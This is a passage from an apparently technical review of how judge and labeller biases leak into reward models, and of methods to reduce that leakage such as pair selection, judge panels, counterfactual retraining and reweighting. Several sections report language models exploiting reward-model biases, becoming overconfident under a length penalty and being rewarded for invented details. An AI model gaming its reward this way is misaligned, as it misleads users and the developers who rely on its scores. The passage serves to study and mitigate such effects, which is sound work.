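Real effects may not be additive, so all four combinations are worth training. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Tulu's data, the choice between Tulu, Llama and Qwen as the base model changed accuracy in mathematics by only about two points. With Skywork's data, the Qwen-based model scored 11 points higher than the Tulu-based one. These figures measure accuracy rather than preferences, and each comes from the best of several runs, but they show that a base model's effect can depend on the labels. The labels' effect may also depend on the base model, since Kim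 and Choi detected no transfer from judges outside the student's model family.

If the developer also used the judge's scores to select the pairs, changing the judge would change both the pairs and the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the developer should first have the second judge relabel the same pairs. Letting the second judge select its own pairs then shows the additional effect of selection.

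*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why a judge's support for its own family's responses should be compared with other judges' support for the same responses. Judges from four model families compared responses from those four families, making 9,312 judgements in all. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, so the Yi judge favoured them by 7.6 points. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's responses by the same amount, with 62.0% support against 54.4% from the other judges. Without this comparison, the Qwen judge would have looked strongly biased and the Yi judge unbiased, because the Yi judge gave the other families' responses about as much support as Yi's.

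Across the four families, this same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for the probability the judge assigned to the text reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Reward models built on a different base model for the swap test may be less useful for training. Malik and colleagues used several reward models to train a Tulu model by reinforcement learning. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the language models trained with them averaged 54.5 to 56.4 across nine tasks, compared with about 60 for those trained with good Tulu-based reward models. The swapped versions may therefore be useful only for diagnosis.

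The training runs also need repeating, since two runs with the same base model and labels can differ by chance. If both judges favor rhyme, switching between them won't remove the reward model's preference for it, which may then wrongly seem to come from the base model. Adding labels from people, or from a judge whose choices didn't depend on rhyme when tested on counterfactual pairs, would help rule this out.

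## Methods for reducing leakage

Developers can reduce leakage when they choose pairs, when they label them, or after training, if the reward model turns out to be biased. The earlier steps require fewer resources, but most direct measurements of bias come from the later ones.

### Pairs that differ in little else

Because a label doesn't show which difference between two responses mattered, a developer can pick pairs with few differences besides the one that counts. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each candidate pair by its reward gap relative to everything else that separates the two responses:

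DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability difference + 1)

The name stands for distance-calibrated reward margin. The edit distance is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The probability difference is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting language model gives the two responses.

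Suppose two goldfish poems have a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 60 and a probability difference of 19. The numerator is about 0.01 and the denominator is 80, so the DCRM is about 0.000125. A second pair has a larger reward gap of 0.05, but its edit distance is 150 and its probability difference is 49. Its DCRM is about 0.0125 / 200 = 0.0000625, half that of the first pair. DCRM therefore selects the first pair, although best-against-worst selection would choose the second for its larger reward gap.

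Huang and Goyal sampled five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and trained language models with DPO. For Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest score gap cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the average gap from 0.042 to 0.036. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate barely changed (22.36% to 22.41%), perhaps because that model's responses were already similar. The method takes little extra computation because it reuses responses and scores the developer already has.

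The reward gap seems to account for most of the formula's benefit. When Huang and Goyal left it out, Llama-2-7B's win rate fell to 14.8%. Leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the ArenaHard score.

They also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in 200 pairs from each dataset. The share of differences that concerned quality and favoured the chosen response went from 43.3% to 44.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 41.8% to 41.5% for Llama-2-7B. The sampling error is about two points, so there is no clear sign that the selected pairs were cleaner.

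The main problem for leakage is that the gap still comes from a scorer with its own biases. Suppose two poems differ only in three line endings, which rhyme in one poem but not in the other. If the scorer favors rhyme, the gap might be 0.02, with an edit distance of 6 and a probability difference of 3. The DCRM is then 0.0005, four times that of the first pair above, although the poems differ only in a matter of taste. Long sampled answers rarely differ by so little, so the risk is probably greatest for short ones. Taking the gap from a scorer unrelated to the judge should help, but Huang and Goyal didn't test this.

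### Panels of judges

When labelling response pairs, a developer can use several judges from unrelated model families. *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) does this for online shopping, to train a ranker that scores how well a product fits a search query. The training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the ranker is in effect a reward model for products.

The test set consists of 23,000 pairs of products that sat next to each other in a shopping search engine's results. These are narrow-gap pairs, where the selection score comes from the search engine. Three judges (Qwen3.5-122B, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A judge's choice counted only if it picked the same product both times, and any other result counted as an abstention.

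| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three judges chose the same product | 1,843 |
| Two chose the same product, one abstained | 4,445 |
| One chose a product, two abstained | 4,223 |
| All three abstained (unanimous ties) | 12,350 |
| Judges chose different products (conflicts) | 139 |

Xue and colleagues kept the first three groups, a total of 10,511 pairs. A single judge that had to pick a winner would also have labelled the 12,350 ties, and many of those labels would have reflected chance or the order of the products. In the 6,427 pairs where at least two judges made a choice, they contradicted each other only 2% of the time. The instructions may have helped by having every judge check firm requirements, such as a stated budget, before weighing anything softer, which leaves less room for taste.

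Allowing ties also changes how much each judge influences the labels. Gemma chose a product rather than a tie in 43% of the 23,000 pairs, DeepSeek in 31% and Qwen in 8.5%, so most of the labels that depend on a single judge come from Gemma. For the ranker's training data, Xue and colleagues applied a stricter rule that required Qwen and Gemma to choose the same product in both orders, and about 4,400 pairs met it.

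Having three judges compare each pair in both orders took 138,000 verdicts, or about 13 for each label kept. The share of pairs that get clean, agreed labels can also fall during training. It dropped from 26% to 6% of a batch when the researchers looked for new pairs that their partly trained ranker scored almost equally, because the judges couldn't separate those products either.

### What agreement misses

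DeepSeek labelled none of the training data, so its choices on the test pairs allowed a rough test for leakage. Among test pairs where at least one judge had abstained, the largest ranker beat an open competitor by 5.2 percentage points when only the training judges had made a choice, and by 2.9 points when DeepSeek had made one too. A ranker that had partly learned its training judges' tastes would show this pattern. However, the two groups also differ in how many judges supported each label, so the result suggests leakage but doesn't establish it.

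The earlier quality-plus-taste model gives a rough estimate of how much filtering helps. With random pairs and one judge, the winner suits that judge's taste better than the loser does in 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no influence. If a second judge's taste is independent and equally strong, dropping every pair on which the two disagree keeps 80% of the pairs and lowers the figure to 59%. Averaging the two judges' scores lowers it to 58% and keeps every pair. Filtering therefore leaves a good part of the taste's influence, and averaging may be the better use of a second judge when both can give scores.

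If the judges share a preference, neither method removes it. In the shopping data, the cheaper product won 58.7% of the pairs with different prices. Shoppers may well prefer cheaper products, or the judges may share an assumption that they do, and adding more judges of the same kind couldn't settle which. Claude Opus 5 agreed with 43 of 45 labels in a spot check, but no human checked any. The trained rankers also leaned further towards cheaper products. When a query's stated budget covered both products and another attribute favoured the more expensive one, the largest ranker picked the cheaper one too often.

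Agreement filters can also remove legitimate preferences. If a third of readers like loose, unrhymed poems and one judge in three represents them, requiring unanimity removes every pair on which that judge disagrees with the others, so the reward model's training data contains no sign of the preference.

A gentler rule is to review cases where judges disagree. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test set for AI agents this way in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Three judges scored each agent's work from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. Cases with scores that differed by two points or more got a further review, and the researchers discarded only those that stayed unclear. None of the judges had generated any of the work, which guards against judges that favour their own output. Review still can't show whether a disagreement reflects a minority taste or a mistake, though repeat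 labels can help.

### Curation guided by people

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide language-model judges. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, selected 26 million, and trained eight reward models on those.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models, tested it against the human labels, and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. This stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds.

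The second stage involved no people. It kept pairs whose existing labels matched the predictions of reward models from the first stage, and sent many of the others to the language-model judges.

RM-Bench tests for style bias by pairing correct with incorrect responses and varying their length and formatting. In its Hard pairs, the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. A Skywork reward model from the previous generation, built on Llama 3.1 8B, got 49.3% of these pairs right, while the new model of the same size got 86.5%.

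The new model also had far more data, but a smaller experiment suggests that the human labels helped. Adding pairs filtered only by language models to a seed dataset raised average benchmark scores by 0.1 points, while adding human-filtered pairs raised them by 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the judges' prompts raised scores by 0.9 points over using the judges alone. The annotation protocol also mattered. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2.

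Like any agreement filter, the second stage can keep biases that the first-stage reward models have. For example, the automated search found that a model in this series rewarded invented details. Curation greatly reduced the biases that RM-Bench measures, but some others remained.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

A developer who knows the bias can add training pairs that contradict it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* starts from pairs in which neither response shows the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to exaggerate that feature and leaves the chosen response unchanged. The reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, and learns, for example, not to prefer a worse answer because it contains jargon.

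The reward models' average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

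The reward models hadn't favoured those last two features more often than people did, but all the new pairs penalised them anyway. A developer should therefore measure the human preference first. Training the model to match that preference might also work better than penalising the feature. If people choose the version with lists 55% of the time, the developer could make pairs of responses that differ only in whether they use lists, and label the one with lists as better in 55% of the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model would then fit a reward gap of about 0.2 instead of an ever larger penalty. The study didn't try this.

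The method also depends on someone listing the right features. RewardExplainer, the trained explainer introduced earlier, can supply candidates. He et al. collect its explanations of a reward model's choices, keep only those that seem unrelated to quality, rewrite rejected responses to include the behaviours they describe, and check that the chosen response is still better. They report that retraining on these pairs made reward models harder to exploit on two benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. But many of the explanations fail a counterfactual check, so a developer should test each candidate before training against it.

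### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

Patterning changes how much each existing pair counts in training, so it needs no new pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs.

They first sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the data about equally well. For each version they recorded the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. (On Easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and on Normal pairs the styles match.) The estimated effect of giving a training pair more weight is

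effect on a test loss = −covariance(test loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

If the versions that do well on a training pair tend to do badly on Hard, giving that pair more weight should worsen performance on Hard. The researchers solved for the smallest set of weight changes that would raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, then retrained the model with the new weights. For the roughly 5% of pairs whose weights came out negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

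A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, for a total of fifteen. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
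| Easy, requests that a model should answer despite safety concerns | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |

With three targets, the gain on Hard almost exactly matched the loss on Easy, and Normal hardly changed. The reward model relied less on style but was no better at identifying correct answers.

The last row shows a serious side effect. Wang and colleagues traced most of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently because training on them rewards length, but it also teaches the model not to refuse reasonable requests. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained.

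The method took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, plus a full retraining for each set of targets. A developer can reuse the weights to some extent. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on the 27B version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The results probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

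Some alternatives take less work. SteerRM, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. Its largest reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, on a different reward model. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that, in a simplified model, a reward model depends less on an irrelevant feature when its training data includes added pairs of equally good responses that differ only in that feature.

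### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias from a reward model can lead training to exploit another. Reward models usually have several biases, and these are correlated in the responses that language models write. Training pushes a language model towards whatever still raises its reward, so if longer responses no longer do, the model may start to exploit a different bias.

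A length penalty could plausibly make answers overconfident. Suppose a developer subtracts 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Deleting a ten-token caveat such as "although the exact date is disputed among historians" then raises the reward by 0.8 points, even if the caveat has no effect on the reward model's score. The answer gets shorter, as the developer wanted, but also sounds more certain than it should.

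The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the reward. As the length penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

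The experiment shows clearly that the penalty did harm, but it is weaker evidence that one bias replaced another. The rise in confidence was small, and some of the lost accuracy may come from answers being too short. The penalty was also fixed rather than based on an estimate of how much this reward model overvalued length, so it may have overcorrected.

A second test evaluated a published method for removing the statistical link between reward and length. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled, the method reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models then penalised length, and in three of those the penalty was stronger than the original bias for or against length. This overcorrection matters because optimisation compares responses to the same prompt, and it was not visible in the pooled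 correlation.

The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that overcorrected or replaced one bias with another, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof uses cases that are identical on the test set and differ only in which language model the reward model will train. The same corrected reward model can therefore improve one language model and damage another. None of the 30 published works the paper surveys reports enough to rule this out, though their corrections may have worked.

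The results above have the same gap. The counterfactual retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and the reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* were both evaluated on fixed test sets, so neither study shows what a language model would do under the corrected reward.

The proposed remedy is to test whether correction replaces one bias with another. The developer uses the reward model before and after correction, either to pick the best of several responses or for a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting models from different families. The developer then compares correctness and tracks other biases, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The paper proves that these measurements can detect substitution if the developer tracks every relevant bias and can measure true quality. Neither condition is easy to meet, and the remedy does not prevent substitution.

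### A procedure for one judge and a limited budget

Suppose a team building a reward model for a chat assistant has one language-model judge and can afford about 300 human labels. At Lambert's prices, the human labels cost between $300 and a few thousand dollars, while 20,000 verdicts from the judge cost less than $200.

1. Look for the judge's tastes first. The team makes 100 counterfactual pairs for length and 100 for lists, shows them to the judge in both orders, and gets one human label for each. Suppose the judge picks the version with lists 80% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. (Tested as a way of finding biases, though with three people per pair.)

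2. Sample five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, all from the language model that the team will later train. (Tested for performance with DPO, where Huang and Goyal found that it usually beat other sources. Untested for leakage.)

3. Score the responses with a free public reward model from another family, after checking on the pairs from step 1 that it doesn't share the judge's liking for lists. For each prompt, take the pair with the smallest edit distance among those with a clear gap. (DCRM's tests give some support for performance. Nobody in these studies tested whether a separate selector reduces leakage.)

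4. Have the judge label each pair in both orders, with ties allowed, and drop the ties and reversals. Labelling a few hundred pairs twice shows how much of what remains is chance. (Xue and colleagues used swapped orders and ties, but didn't isolate their effect on leakage.)

5. Count how often the response with lists wins when only one response has them. If the rate is well above 55%, add a few hundred pairs that differ only in their lists, and label 55% of them in favour of the lists. (Tested only in the cruder form that always punishes the feature, which helped with three biases out of five.)

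6. Train the reward model and repeat step 1 with new pairs. Then let it pick the best of 16 responses from each of two unrelated language models. Compare the picks with random responses for length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy on questions with known answers, and spend the last 100 human labels on which response people prefer. (Proved sufficient under strong assumptions. Untested as a way of reducing leakage.)

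If the preference for lists persists, swapping the judge and the base model can show its source. None of these studies tested the steps together. A team that must save money should probably cut the number of pairs before it cuts the human labels, since only human labels can reveal a preference that the judge and the selector share. However, using fewer pairs leaves more of the base model's own preferences in place.
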